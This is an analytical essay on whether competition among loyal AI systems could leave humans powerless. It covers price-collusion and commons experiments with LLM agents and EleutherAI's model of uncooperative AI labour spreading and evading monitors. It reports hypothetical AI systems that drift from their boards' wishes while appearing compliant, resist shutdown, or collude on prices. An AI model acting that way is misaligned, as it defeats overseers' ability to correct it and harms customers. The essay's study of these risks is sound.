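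All four versions end with human extinction, as the companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen that machines can do without. The same person wrote all four, so their shared ending is not evidence of how likely that outcome is. They do show that a reader can replace the managers with engineers, or inattentive banks with alert ones, and the plot stays just as believable.

The post treats war the same way. Two countries each promise to annihilate the other if attacked, and one country's sensors falsely detect an attack. The result is the same whether a computer launches the missiles or an officer with orders to trust the computer does. Better sensors would help, and so would making the two countries less quick to retaliate against each other.

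### Why fixing one company is not enough

Suppose a regulator shuts down the most automated freight company. Its customers still have goods to move, so they go to the second most automated one, which buys the trucks. Giving the first company a perfectly obedient AI and a cautious board would not help either. In the game above, it would be the only company to restrain itself and would end up at −2, while the other nine would have the same reasons to carry on.

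Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down individual companies won't stop such a process, and may be harder than changing the conditions they all face. He would like both AI systems with strong preferences against pushing humans aside and measures that reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level. He doesn't specify that level, and says it still needs working out. He also doesn't think every process of this kind is bad. For example, he supports a proposal for regulators to compete with one another, hoping that the same sort of pressure would improve the rules.

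How much one company matters depends on how easily others can replace it. Frontier AI laboratories are harder to replace than freight companies because there are so few of them. Even so, if the leading laboratory closed tomorrow, several rivals would be close behind, and open models would probably soon match what it had already released. The closure would delay AI development somewhat, which might be valuable, but it wouldn't change its direction.

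The story also relies on markets being extremely efficient. A researcher who reviewed the post, and who has everyone he mentors read it, still found this part unconvincing. He objects in the comments that it assumes a large part of the economy always can and does make the most efficient change. Real companies can stay inefficient for decades if they are big enough, and customers sometimes revolt. He thinks more careful scenarios could answer these objections, but the objections at least suggest that the process would be slower and patchier than in the story, with more opportunities to interrupt it.

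### Where would a loyal firm go wrong?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised the most serious challenge to the production web in a long exchange with Critch shortly after the post appeared. Christiano asked at what point a firm whose AI was aligned with its shareholders would act against their interests.

He accepted that competition makes firms produce a lot and reinvest most of the proceeds, but argued that a loyal firm could do all that, automate completely, trade with other automated firms, and still hand over its wealth when shareholders asked. If oxygen were running out, its AI would work as hard at securing oxygen as it had at building factories. Long before then, an aligned chief executive would have explained the situation to the board. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, also thought the systems in the story looked misaligned in the ordinary way.

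In Critch's reply, the automated chief executive at first checks in with the board regularly. The check-ins slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer of them. The AI may warn that it will then follow the board's wishes less closely, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting check-ins, but none manages to arrange it. This is the ten-company game again, with check-ins as the restraint. Critch also objected to treating alignment as something a system either has or lacks, since an AI that gets 99.99% of its decisions right will still get about a hundred in every million wrong.

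Christiano was not persuaded. He answered that an AI is a central example of misalignment if it keeps its board happy day to day while drifting away from what the board really wants, or if it behaves well only when somebody can check.

They also disagreed about how much a firm would lose by looking after people. Christiano thought it would lose very little. He estimated that if everyone else reinvests 99% of their income and you reinvest 95%, your share of the world will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold. On the simplest model, in which wealth grows in proportion to the share of income reinvested, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his point. The estimate fits his strategy-stealing assumption, that humans can match any strategy an unaligned AI uses to gain long-run influence.

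Critch agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early stages. In one scenario, two countries both want to preserve human values. A faction that cares only about efficiency gains ground in one country, which pulls ahead, and the other tolerates a similar faction to keep up. Each step is too small to prompt a summit between the leaders, and eventually the two factions cooperate with each other better than the two countries do. Christiano asked why American widget makers would share their know-how with Chinese ones, when a firm that gives away its secrets loses out to firms that sell theirs. Critch answered that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained by it, but this is true of any two firms, including firms that care about people.

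Carl Shulman, who also writes about the long-term effects of AI, raised a more political objection. He argued that a few governments have authority over most of the world's economy, and they have gone to war over much less than human extinction. If their AI advisers were even roughly honest, they would warn these governments that unregulated competition was about to kill them, and there are few enough governments involved to make a deal. Shulman added that this could change if AI let tiny firms and countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could prevent it, which has not happened yet.

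In 2021, Critch guessed that there was at least a 10% chance of a race to the bottom between two or more cultures ending in extinction this century, and about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single power.

Christiano seems right that if factories keep running while their owners run out of air, some AI is not doing what its owner wants. Critch doesn't fully explain how AI systems that follow their owners' wishes would lead to that outcome, but he is more convincing about the earlier steps. A board can give up a little supervision at each meeting, with a good reason each time, and later regret the overall result. This can happen even if every AI does what its owner wants, and it is enough to produce a world in which companies run without human direction even though most directors would prefer otherwise.

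Much of the remaining dispute is over how much check-ins slow a company down, and neither of them had a figure for that. If an honest AI can keep its board properly informed in an hour a week, the delay is trivial and will hardly hurt the company against its rivals. But few companies will wait three months for a board to understand a plan that rivals carry out in a day.

### Price-setting agents

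Experiments can at least show how groups of AI agents behave when each agent has its own employer. Most of the early work is about prices. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) gave each of two simulated firms a GPT-4 agent and had the agents set prices for 300 rounds. The agents saw past prices and their own sales, and kept short notes from one round to the next. They could not communicate with each other, and their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that they collude.

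Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts, and prices settled above the competitive level with both. One prompt included a reminder that undercutting a rival usually means selling more. The other repeated that profit was the goal, and it led to profits close to what a monopolist owning both firms would have made. Concern about price wars seemed to keep the agents' prices high. To test this, the researchers rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more. They later got similar results with GPT-5.2 at a high level of reasoning, so the behaviour is not limited to older models.

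Some evidence also comes from outside the laboratory. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) reports that economists studying German petrol stations found that margins rose where both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not where only one did.

The firms wanted this outcome, since they asked for profit and got it at their customers' expense. If anything, the result counts against the second premise, because the sellers face much the same temptation as the ten companies. In Lee's market of four firms, a seller that undercuts three rivals charging the monopoly price raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and cuts theirs to 0.08. The agents mostly resist doing this, without exchanging messages. They can do so because they meet every round and see every price, as in the repeated version of the game. Competing AI agents can evidently restrain themselves when the benefit goes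 to their own side.

Lee tested whether collusion depends on all the firms using the same model. He set up markets with cheap models from four suppliers in 11 combinations and ran each combination 20 times for 200 rounds. When all four firms used the same model, they captured 79% of the available monopoly gain with Claude, 72% with Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek. Mixing the models made no significant difference on average, although firms colluded less when each used a different supplier's model. So customers get only patchy protection when firms buy AI from different vendors.

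In 14 of the 20 GPT runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers stopped buying, and on average the firms made less than they would have under ordinary competition. Four of the Gemini markets got stuck at a price of 3.00. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each firm was earning less than half the competitive profit.

Neither the firms nor their customers could want this result, but competition didn't cause it. By Lee's demand formula, any one of the frozen firms could have made about fourteen times as much profit by cutting its price to 2.00. More competition would have fixed the problem within a round or two. The agents didn't know the formula and were running with as little reasoning as their suppliers allow, so this looks like incompetence, which better models may well avoid.

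### Agents that share a resource

Shared resources are closer to the situation the argument describes. GovSim, a simulation from 2024, had language-model agents manage a fishery, a pasture and a pollution problem. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of the models kept the resource going, and that most of those that failed could not reason about the long-term effects of what they took.

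Newer models still have trouble. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of one model manage four households that shared an energy reserve. Each household needed 10 kilowatt-hours a night and had 7.25 left over from the day, so together they were 11 short. The reserve refilled itself, fastest when it was half full. Each agent was responsible for keeping its own electricity on, and was warned in its prompt that heavy use could leave less for the whole group later. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had taken.

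Small GPT, Gemini and Grok models behaved the same way across 180 runs. When the reserve could refill by 11 or more units a night, the agents maintained it. When it could refill by at most 9.17, they took too much, and within five to seven rounds it had typically fallen below the level at which it refills fastest. They then had to buy more power from the grid, which each had been trying to avoid.

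No principal wanted this outcome, since all four households ended up worse supplied than they needed to be, but the cause is less clear. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that purely selfish households would preserve the reserve without any agreement, as long as each valued the next round at 95% of the present one. At 90%, they would run it down much as the AI agents did. So the incentives did not force the agents to run down the reserve. The agents behaved like impatient people, and an AI that planned further ahead for the same selfish household might have avoided the loss.

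A third design leaves less room for that explanation. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users who each choose an AI model and tell it to act either selfishly or for the common good. The model writes a strategy in words, then turns it into code, which plays against other users' strategies in groups of 4 or 64. Afterwards, each user compares results with a randomly chosen user and tends to copy whoever earned more. The researchers repeated this for 2,000 generations in three games.

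In the public goods game, a player can contribute 1 unit, which doubles in value before everyone shares it equally. In the collective risk game, at least half the players must contribute to prevent a disaster. In the last game, players harvest a resource that regrows. The figures below show the users' final total on a scale from the worst possible (0%) to the best possible (100%).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
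|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In the large groups, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with selfish agents. The public goods game illustrates why. A contributor gets back half of what it puts in when the group has 4 members, but only about 3% when it has 64, so freeloaders in the larger group do visibly better. Small groups also help cooperation because some happen to consist entirely of cooperators, who then earn enough for others to copy them.

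This experiment comes closest to the second premise. Each user copies a setup that worked for somebody else, and together they arrive at nearly the worst possible result. Users choose selfish agents, but none of them has any reason to want everyone else to do the same. Greater intelligence would not obviously help, because freeloading in a large group is a correct response to the incentives.

The study's design also partly produces this result, because the payoffs make freeloading profitable, and Willis and colleagues assume that users copy high earners and have no way to agree on rules or build a reputation. They present the result as a sign of risk, not a prediction of what real assistants will do. It shows only that Claude, Gemini and GPT don't cooperate enough on their own to overcome incentives like these. They might do fine with other incentives, as the groups of four did with the shared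 resource.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a version of the fishery that does let agents make rules. Five agents discuss their catch, write proposed laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The agents readily drafted laws that would save the group, including some that expelled members, and then voted them down. In the harshest setting, fishing alone could not feed all five, so some of them stood to lose under any law that worked.

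## Whether people with loyal AI systems would keep their influence

The third premise is that loyal AI does not let people keep their influence. This premise would be false if the strategy-stealing assumption behind Christiano's reply to the production web held.

### Ninety-nine groups against one

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) imagines a world where humans control 99% of resources and an unaligned AI controls the other 1%. The humans form 99 groups, each with 1% of resources and an AI system as capable as the unaligned one. If the unaligned AI buys chip factories or spends its profits on designing a better successor, each group can do the same. With equal resources, equal skill and no other advantage, each of the hundred competitors can expect 1% of long-run influence, so the humans together can expect 99%.

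Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is that for anything an unaligned AI could do to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could do something equivalent and gain about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources and power that people can later use for whatever they turn out to want. The assumption's name comes from the mathematics of board games, where one can sometimes prove that the second player has no winning strategy by showing that the first player could use it instead.

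The symmetry step comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* (2017). In a unit-sum game, each player i of n chooses an action Aᵢ and gets a share sᵢ(X, A₁, …, Aₙ), where X is some fact about the world that the players may not know, such as which resources will turn out to be valuable. No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1. The game is symmetric if swapping two players' actions swaps their shares and leaves the other shares unchanged.

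Taylor proved that for any whole number k above 1 and any X, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players in a symmetric game of this kind can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the total. In Christiano's example, k is 100. In the proof, the majority splits into k − 1 groups, each the size of its opponent, and each group picks its actions at random from the same distribution the opponent uses. By symmetry, all k groups, including the opponent, expect the same share. The shares can't add up to more than 1, so the opponent expects at most 1/k and the majority gets the rest.

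A minority has no such guarantee. Suppose every player names a number from 1 to 100, and the players who named the most popular number split the prize. A majority can secretly agree on a random number, leaving each outsider a 1% chance of guessing it. Strategy-stealing therefore protects people only while they, or AI systems loyal to them, hold most of the resources.

A majority can get less than its proportional share when the numbers don't divide evenly. Suppose five people each put in a dollar and choose red or blue, and those who chose the less popular colour split the pot. Two allies who always choose different colours can hold the other three, who are 60% of the players, to at most half the money. This rounding effect hardly matters when the opponent has only 1%.

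### What the theorem leaves out

In Taylor's game the total is fixed, so the players cannot destroy any of it by fighting over it, as real competitors can. Each of the ten companies in the earlier game could keep a tenth of all influence and still end up with 0 when it could have had 7. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes competition that leaves everyone worse off, which everyone involved would like to stop, from competition that favours some values over others. Strategy-stealing addresses only the second kind, so humans could keep 99% of influence and still be unable to slow anything down.

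The theorem also concerns expected shares. An expected 99% could mean a 99% chance of keeping everything and a 1% chance of losing everything, which most people would consider much worse than a certain loss of 1%. The theorem treats humans as one coalition, so its conclusion would still hold if a single family ended up with nearly all of the 99%.

Copying is also difficult because the majority has to know its opponent's strategy, and the best move usually depends on one's position. For example, a company in Brazil can't copy a rival in Rotterdam by buying the warehouse next door. Taylor suggests that the humans would have to copy the opponent's way of turning its circumstances into a plan, but leaves open how they could do that. The groups don't have to coordinate with one another, but each has to be as well coordinated internally as the AI is. If eight billion people were split into 99 groups,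 the roughly 80 million people in each group would have to act like a single program.

### Eleven ways it could fail

Christiano treats his assumption as a plausible default, without claiming to have proved it, and lists eleven ways it could fail. The one that worries him most is that alignment may be hard. If the most capable AI systems all wanted to make paperclips, building one would only help people who also wanted paperclips. Assuming that AI systems are loyal rules out this failure by definition. He also mentions that our civilisation might have some of its influence through simulations of it, which could make the best strategy hard to guess, but he sees no clear reason why this would favour one side.

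The other nine can all occur even when AI is loyal. The dangerous 1% would then be people or firms with unusual aims, whose AI systems serve them faithfully.

Two of the nine problems arise because an AI serving humans has to look after them. People need food, clean air and working ecosystems, so a rival that needs none of these can threaten them with a plague. People can also change their minds, so if an AI's goal is whatever Anna wants, a rival can redirect the AI by manipulating Anna. Both problems are milder in the obedient-AI world, because every rival has a human owner who breathes the same air and can also be persuaded. Some asymmetry remains, since a fanatic who speaks to nobody is harder to manipulate than someone with friends.

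Another reason persuasion can be lopsided is that some ideas spread more easily than others. A movement with a simple creed can recruit by argument, while people with subtler values may have no equally catchy message. Values also drift over generations. A sixteenth-century nobleman with precise wishes for the twenty-first century had no good way to bring them about, however rich he was. Christiano worries less about this drift, partly because our own values came from earlier generations making way for later ones. He would be more concerned about changes with no historical parallel, such as those genetic engineering might cause.

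Organisations can also acquire aims of their own. If organisations that chase short-term measures of success outperform the others, society may end up chasing those measures whatever its members prefer. Christiano thought in 2019 that organisations still had much less power than people to pursue their own aims, since most of a company's influence passes to people through wages and dividends. That argument is partly about wages, so it weakens if companies have fewer employees. A related problem is that interests are easier to combine when the aims behind them are easy to write down. Two investors who want only money can merge their interests in a short contract, while two towns that want to flourish may argue for years about what that means.

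People with loyal AI systems could also lose influence to agents who make threats or take reckless risks. Suppose 99% of agents want one thing and 1% want another, and the 1% credibly threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. The majority can't copy this strategy, because it would be threatening to destroy a world that is mostly its own. Similarly, somebody who doesn't mind a small chance of catastrophe can use profitable technologies that cautious people avoid. Christiano had no firm view on how serious the threats would be, but thought recklessness was probably a minor problem, because deliberate destruction seemed easier than accidental destruction. That comparison offers little reassurance if both are becoming easier.

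The last failure is that people want things other than future influence, such as holidays and hospitals for their parents. If the 1% spends everything on the future and the 99% spends only a tenth, the ratio is 1 to 9.9, and the 1% can expect about 9% of long-run influence. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic dynamics. Whether it happens only once depends on how people spend, as the example of compound growth below shows.

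### An AI that respects its user's mistakes

In the discussion under Christiano's post, Wei Dai, another writer on AI risk, raised a more basic problem, which is a tension between an AI being correctable and being competitive. People make poor strategic decisions, so an AI that defers to those decisions will do worse than one that works out what its user ultimately wants and pursues it with superhuman skill, especially if rivals are ready to exploit the errors. Some strategies may also be too subtle for a human to understand, and a person who has to understand a strategy before approving it cannot copy such strategies.

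Christiano replied that he had in mind instructions like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it", rather than "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable". An AI can follow the first instruction while using all the information rival systems have about which resources are worth having. The user only has to remain able to decide what happens to the proceeds, and doesn't have to understand the plan.

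Dai answered that Christiano seemed to be using two meanings of what a user wants. Christiano meant narrow wishes, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday, when he argued that such an AI was safe, but broad ones, such as acquiring influence, when he argued that it was competitive. Christiano said that the narrow systems were only a step in training, and that the AI people would use would serve the preferences they'd have on reflection. But this makes loyalty harder to check. If an AI concludes that its owner would, on reflection, want it to keep running, it might resist when the owner tries to turn it off.

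This dispute complicates the definition of loyal AI. An AI that needs its owner's approval for each step is easy to supervise but slow. If the owner instead says "do what I'd want if I thought about it", the AI is fast, but the owner has to trust its judgement of what they would want. People already delegate in this second way to fund managers, which suggests that Christiano's broad instruction is workable for money. However, a pension saver can compare her fund with the market, while there is no published benchmark for whether she is still in control.

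Christiano conceded that people might hand their resources to an AI project that seemed like a good idea at the time, without caring much about the long-term future. A loyal AI can advise them against this but can't forbid it.

### A gap of two percentage points

If the 1% grows at 5% a year and the 99% at 3%, the two become equal after about 239 years, because solving 1 × 1.05ᵗ = 99 × 1.03ᵗ gives t = ln 99 / ln(1.05/1.03).

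These growth rates could arise if everyone earned 5% on their wealth, while the 99% spent 2% of theirs each year and the 1% spent nothing. But the result depends on whether the 99% increase their spending as their wealth grows. The last column below shows what happens if they spend 2% of their wealth in the first year and never raise that amount.

| Years | Share of the 1% if the majority's spending grows with its wealth | Share of the 1% if the majority's spending stays fixed |
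|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 50 | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 6.5% | 1.6% |
| 200 | 32% | 1.7% |
| 239 | 50% | 1.7% |
| 300 | 76% | 1.7% |

If people's spending is fixed, the majority permanently keeps more than 98% of the wealth, and Christiano's "one-time advantage" is the right description. Feeding and housing everyone costs a certain amount, which is trivial in an economy a thousand times larger. If people instead spend a constant proportion of their wealth on present enjoyment, the advantage compounds and the patient minority eventually owns nearly everything.

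Apart from spending, a gap could also open if the majority refused profitable but cruel or dangerous investments, or lost time waiting for boards to approve plans. Large owners might also get better returns because they can afford the newest models and enough chips to run them.

Other things could close the gap. People who can buy shares in whatever the fast growers own will see their wealth grow at the same rate, minus what they spend. A majority that still controls the government can tax the largest fortunes. Growth may also run into physical limits. If it stopped after a century in the first case, the 1% would be left with 6.5%.

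If AI made both growth rates ten times higher, 50% and 30%, the crossing would come after 32 years rather than two centuries, leaving much less time to notice and respond.

### Whether owning capital is enough

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that owning capital probably won't be enough to secure a future in which people stop working and live off their investments. He grants that humanity could in principle become a class of rentiers, contributing little or nothing to production and collecting most of the surplus, and that this may be close to the best case from a purely human perspective.

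Europe's landed aristocracy is an uncomfortable precedent. Before industrialisation, it owned much of the wealth and held most of the political power, but it then lost ground to people who built and ran factories. Land had been the main asset of the old economy and gave its owners a head start in the new one, which many of them failed to use.

One reply is that people with loyal AI systems could copy the strategies that work for others, which is known as strategy-stealing. The landowners who did badly kept their money in farmland, while some of those who had coal under their estates or invested in industry did very well. A loyal and capable AI would have advised a landowner to sell his fields in time. Shareholders already let professionals move their money into industries they know nothing about, and they receive dividends without doing any of the work.

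Founders of new businesses usually keep a large stake, and outside investors pay a price that already reflects much of the expected profit. If loyal AI systems start most new businesses, the founders' gains would go to whoever owns those systems. Humans would still own everything, but the wealth gap between the owners of the best AI and people with ordinary savings would keep growing. If AI systems could own property themselves, some of the gains would go to them instead of to humans.

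Ownership is also a legal claim that depends on courts and police being willing to enforce it, and people may lose their leverage over the state that employs those officials. Most people also own very little except their ability to work. Under the strategy-stealing argument, each group gets a share of influence in proportion to the resources it starts with. Once AI can do a cleaner's or an accountant's job more cheaply, her ability to work is worth close to nothing, so a share in proportion to it would not protect her.

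The third premise is therefore weaker than it looks for people with substantial capital and good AI, at least as long as the law is enforced. It is still quite strong for everyone else, unless governments spread ownership more widely before wages fall.

### Whether good values can compete

People could also keep their property but lose much of what makes life worth living, if competition rewarded those who cared about other things. Bostrom's 2004 essay describes two ways this could happen among copyable software minds. In one, the minds contract out more and more of their thinking to specialised modules because it's cheaper, until the economy is efficient but nobody in it is conscious. In the other, much as in Assadi's example of digital workers, the minds stay conscious but give up humour, art, play and idle conversation.

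Bostrom thought that preventing this would require controlling evolution, and that only a "singleton" could do it. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, which might be a democratic world government or something much worse.

Strategy-stealing could let people keep their influence without a world government. Someone who loves music can work as hard as a rival who loves nothing, and listen to the music after winning. Carlsmith makes a similar point with a security guard whose work watching over a sleeping child is directed by the parents' love for the child. Humans may be unable to compete as workers in a world of advanced AI, but their values could still direct very competitive machines.

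This strategy works only against rivals who are also saving resources for later use. Carlsmith describes an agent with "locust-like" values, which isn't saving for anything and wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Even an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips would hesitate to burn a whole galaxy for a 1% gain in speed, because it wants to turn the galaxy into paperclips. The locust-like agent would burn it. The paperclip AI would therefore sign a treaty against such waste to protect resources it wants to use, but the locust-like agent would have no reason to sign.

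This could happen without a misaligned AI. An owner who told a perfectly loyal AI to reinvest everything forever would create something locust-like, and would correspond to the 1% in the table above. People could do this out of vanity or for a bet.

Competition may also favour people who don't mind being replaced by something different. Growing quickly means making successors, such as new AI versions, subsidiaries and distant colonies. Someone who cares what those successors value has to check each one before letting it act on its own, while someone who would be happy with any powerful descendant can skip the checks. Countries that sent out colonies freely often lost control of them, but they also had a large influence on the world.

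Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need some limits on competition, at least with locust-like agents. The idea frightens him, because whoever enforced the limits would have to stop new kinds of agents from arising or growing, which would give a tyrant an excellent excuse. How much is at stake depends partly on whether whoever reaches a resource first can easily defend it. If so, the locusts get only what they reach first. One critic put the chance of this at about 80% for conflict in space, and on that estimate leaving the locusts unrestrained would lose perhaps a fifth of the future's value. Carlsmith is also unsure how bleak the locusts' world would be, because they would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and outwit rivals, and consciousness might come with that intelligence.

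Millidge is more hopeful about competition, although he doubts that capital will protect people. In a talk in December 2025, he pointed to plankton, which are enormously varied even though they live in a nearly uniform ocean under extreme competition. No single species has replaced the others, because when one does very well, others evolve to exploit it and its advantage shrinks. Human kindness also evolved under harsh competition, because groups whose members helped one another outcompeted the rest. Even anger is useful, since it leads people to punish cheats.

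Millidge thinks competition has to meet certain conditions to produce values we would recognise. There must be many agents with roughly equal power, so that they can band together against a bully. They have to gain from trade, meet repeatedly, remember who cheated and be able to communicate. Calculating whether betrayal would benefit them must also take too much effort to do every time, which makes a rule like "thou shalt not steal" a useful shortcut. An AI that could do the calculation easily might cooperate just as often, but only while it calculated that betrayal wouldn't benefit it.

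AI systems could satisfy some of these conditions better than people do. They can exchange information faster and forget less, and may be able to inspect one another's code for signs of deceit. It seems doubtful that they would meet other conditions, such as having equal power or even remaining separate agents, since they might merge.

Critics in the discussion of the talk objected that cooperation among machines needn't include humans. Human cooperation, for example, has done very little for chickens. Companies already have reputations and make and keep agreements, but a world containing only companies would be a dead one. Another critic distinguished caring about a friend from having learned that friendliness is useful. People quickly drop learned habits when circumstances change, such as when they find a better calendar, and an AI could drop friendliness in the same way.

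A defender of the talk accepted much of this, saying that competition can produce goodness but doesn't do so reliably, and that cooperation need not involve humans. That reading of the evidence seems right to me, but it means Millidge's argument supports a narrower conclusion than it first appears to. The argument gives a reason to expect that a world of competing AI systems would be complicated and fairly orderly. People would be partners in that world only if they, or machines acting for them, still had something the other systems needed.

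### When AI builds the next AI

Everything so far has assumed that loyal AI stays loyal. That may become harder to ensure once AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. *Dynamical models of AI governability*, a 2026 paper from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, models this as a contest between two pools of AI labour. Cooperative labour helps people oversee and correct future systems, while uncooperative labour makes those systems harder to oversee and tends to produce uncooperative successors.

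Leaving out human developers, whose share shrinks as AI labour grows, the main equations are:

q′ = γ(Fᵤ/F − q)

Fᵤ = (1 − O)[k(1 − q) + rq]

Here q is the uncooperative share of AI labour, and q′ is how fast that share changes as total AI labour grows. F is all new AI labour, Fᵤ is its uncooperative part, and γ sets how quickly new labour replaces old. O is the fraction of uncooperative work that developers have found and fixed. The "leakage" rate k is how often cooperative work produces uncooperative systems by accident, and r is how well uncooperative work reproduces itself compared with cooperative work.

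| Input | Central value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative share today | 5% | Monitors and audits find about 2.5%, and may catch half |
| Leakage (k) | 6.2% | The rate that would explain today's share |
| Relative reproduction (r) | 1 | Assumed equal |
| Time to halve a known misbehaviour | 4 months | Anthropic's audits of successive models |
| Time for AI labour to double | 5 months | Between growth in revenue and growth in technical capacity |
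| Skill and effort at evasion, relative to monitoring | 2 to 1 | Judgement |

EleutherAI sets r at 1, so that both pools reproduce equally, partly because of strategy-stealing, the idea that either pool can copy whatever the other does to spread itself. But equal reproduction doesn't protect the majority, because the leak runs only from the cooperative pool to the uncooperative one, whereas no player in Taylor's game ever changes sides. If developers fixed nothing, the uncooperative share would eventually reach 100%, however small the leak. If they steadily fixed 28%, EleutherAI's estimate for today, and turned all the fixed work to cooperative use, the share would settle at about 14%.

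The full model gives a worse result because uncooperative systems also work on avoiding detection. With the central settings, the share of uncooperative systems settles at about 25%. It passes 10%, the level EleutherAI treats as high risk, roughly 1.4 years after AI contributes as much to AI development as humans do. Tripling the monitoring effort, fixing known problems six times faster, or halving the leakage would each keep the share below 10%. When the researchers repeatedly drew the uncertain inputs at random, 35% of the runs ended well.

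Watching for misbehaviour helps only somewhat. If observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's when AI labour equals human labour, the chance of a good outcome rises from 35% to 60%. If it is higher, the chance falls to 29%. For every good path in the sample, there was a bad path whose observed misbehaviour stayed within two percentage points of the good path's indefinitely.

The model predicts that newer audits will find more misbehaviour in the same older AI systems, and Anthropic's published scores generally show this. But that prediction is fairly easy to get right, and its success is weak evidence about whether uncooperative work will reproduce itself, which it hardly does at present. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* describes uncooperative traits as unable to survive today without human help, but predicts that this will change. The model's central run treats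 all misbehaviour as if it already reproduced itself. If only a tenth of it does, the uncooperative share ends up at around 1.5%.

The model's developer writes in *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control* that he puts little weight on its outputs as predictions, and their sensitivity to r shows why. Raising r by 3 or 4% turns the 25% plateau into a complete takeover, while lowering it below 0.7 brings the share under 10%. Strategy-stealing can make it plausible that two sides are roughly evenly matched, but it can't establish a match to within 3%.

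## How institutions could stop answering to people

Most people own too little for loyal AI to preserve much influence for them. Until now they have also had influence because institutions need them. An employer who can't replace her staff has to listen to them, and a government that relies on income tax has a reason to keep people healthy and in work. The fourth premise is that institutions will stop depending on people, and that the resulting loss of influence will be hard to reverse. The first part is fairly plausible if AI keeps improving, but the second needs a separate argument.

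### Six claims about dependence

Jan Kulveit and colleagues make the fullest case in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which builds on six claims:

1. Large social systems such as the economy and the state serve human preferences fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because the systems run on human work and thought.
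3. If the systems rely less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If enough of them drift together, people could become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

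The second claim, which is the most original, is that a government answers to the people who carry out its orders as well as to voters. A clerk or police officer who thinks an order is wrong can be slow to carry it out. No society has ever run without this check, so it is hard to know how much it matters.

Being needed doesn't by itself give people influence. Plantation owners depended completely on enslaved workers, who had almost no say in anything. People also need to be able to refuse to cooperate and survive the consequences, which usually takes some combination of law, savings and organisation. AI could end institutions' dependence on people even in countries where people have all three.

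The first claim is also open to dispute. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 US policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that when a majority of citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. If they are right, ordinary Americans have less influence to lose than the claim suggests. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that present institutions serve people to some degree and that AI could make them do so less. That is enough for their argument, but without a baseline measurement, it is hard to tell whether a decline has begun.

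### What people supply and what could replace it

People have leverage over firms as workers, who can resign or strike, and as customers, who can shop elsewhere. AI threatens their leverage as workers first, but their leverage as customers doesn't last much longer if most customers live on wages. Firms sell to whoever has money, which in the production web story came to mean other automated firms.

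Culture relies on people to make it and pass it on. Someone has to write a song, and other people have to like it enough to sing it. This roughly limits how harmful a belief can be and still spread, since a creed that quickly ruins its followers leaves too few people to pass it on. AI can now write the material and choose who sees it, and AI agents that read reviews and news for their users are becoming part of the audience. A sales pitch could then spread because it works on agents, even if every human who read it found it repellent.

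Citizens contribute to the state in three ways that Kulveit and colleagues examine: they pay taxes, staff the security forces and run the legal system. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper proposing a tax on AI use, give a formula for the first of these, which they take from the economists Korinek and Lockwood. The most that a government can raise from taxes on labour, as a share of the whole economy, is

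(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to the tax. To take illustrative values, if ε is 0.5 and capital's share rises from 40% to 90%, the ceiling falls from about 46% of the economy to under 10%.

This need not bankrupt the government. *AI and the Economy* (2026) offers the hopeful view that AI-driven growth will enlarge the tax base, so governments can spend more on health, schools and courts without raising tax rates. The arithmetic can work. If the economy in the example also grew fivefold, the most the government could collect from labour would stay roughly the same. But that would be a small part of what it could collect in total, and most of the rest would come from whoever owned the machines. The government could easily afford good schools, but it would no longer need them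 to raise enough revenue.

Soldiers and police officers can limit a government's power by refusing orders. Several revolutions have succeeded because troops would not fire on a crowd. A machine that always obeys the interior minister would not refuse, and it has no relatives among the protesters, so loyal AI makes this particular problem worse. Judges, jurors and court clerks can also refuse to cooperate. An automated legal system could remove that check and produce rules faster than any citizen could read them.

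A loss in one system can then spread to others. Suppose a country automates its lorries and 400,000 drivers lose their jobs. Their union shrinks, and the party it used to fund has less money for campaigns. The government now collects from six fleet operators the tax it used to collect from the drivers, so it listens to the operators. The operators also buy most of the advertising in the regional news, which is now mostly written by AI, and coverage of the drivers' complaints all but stops.

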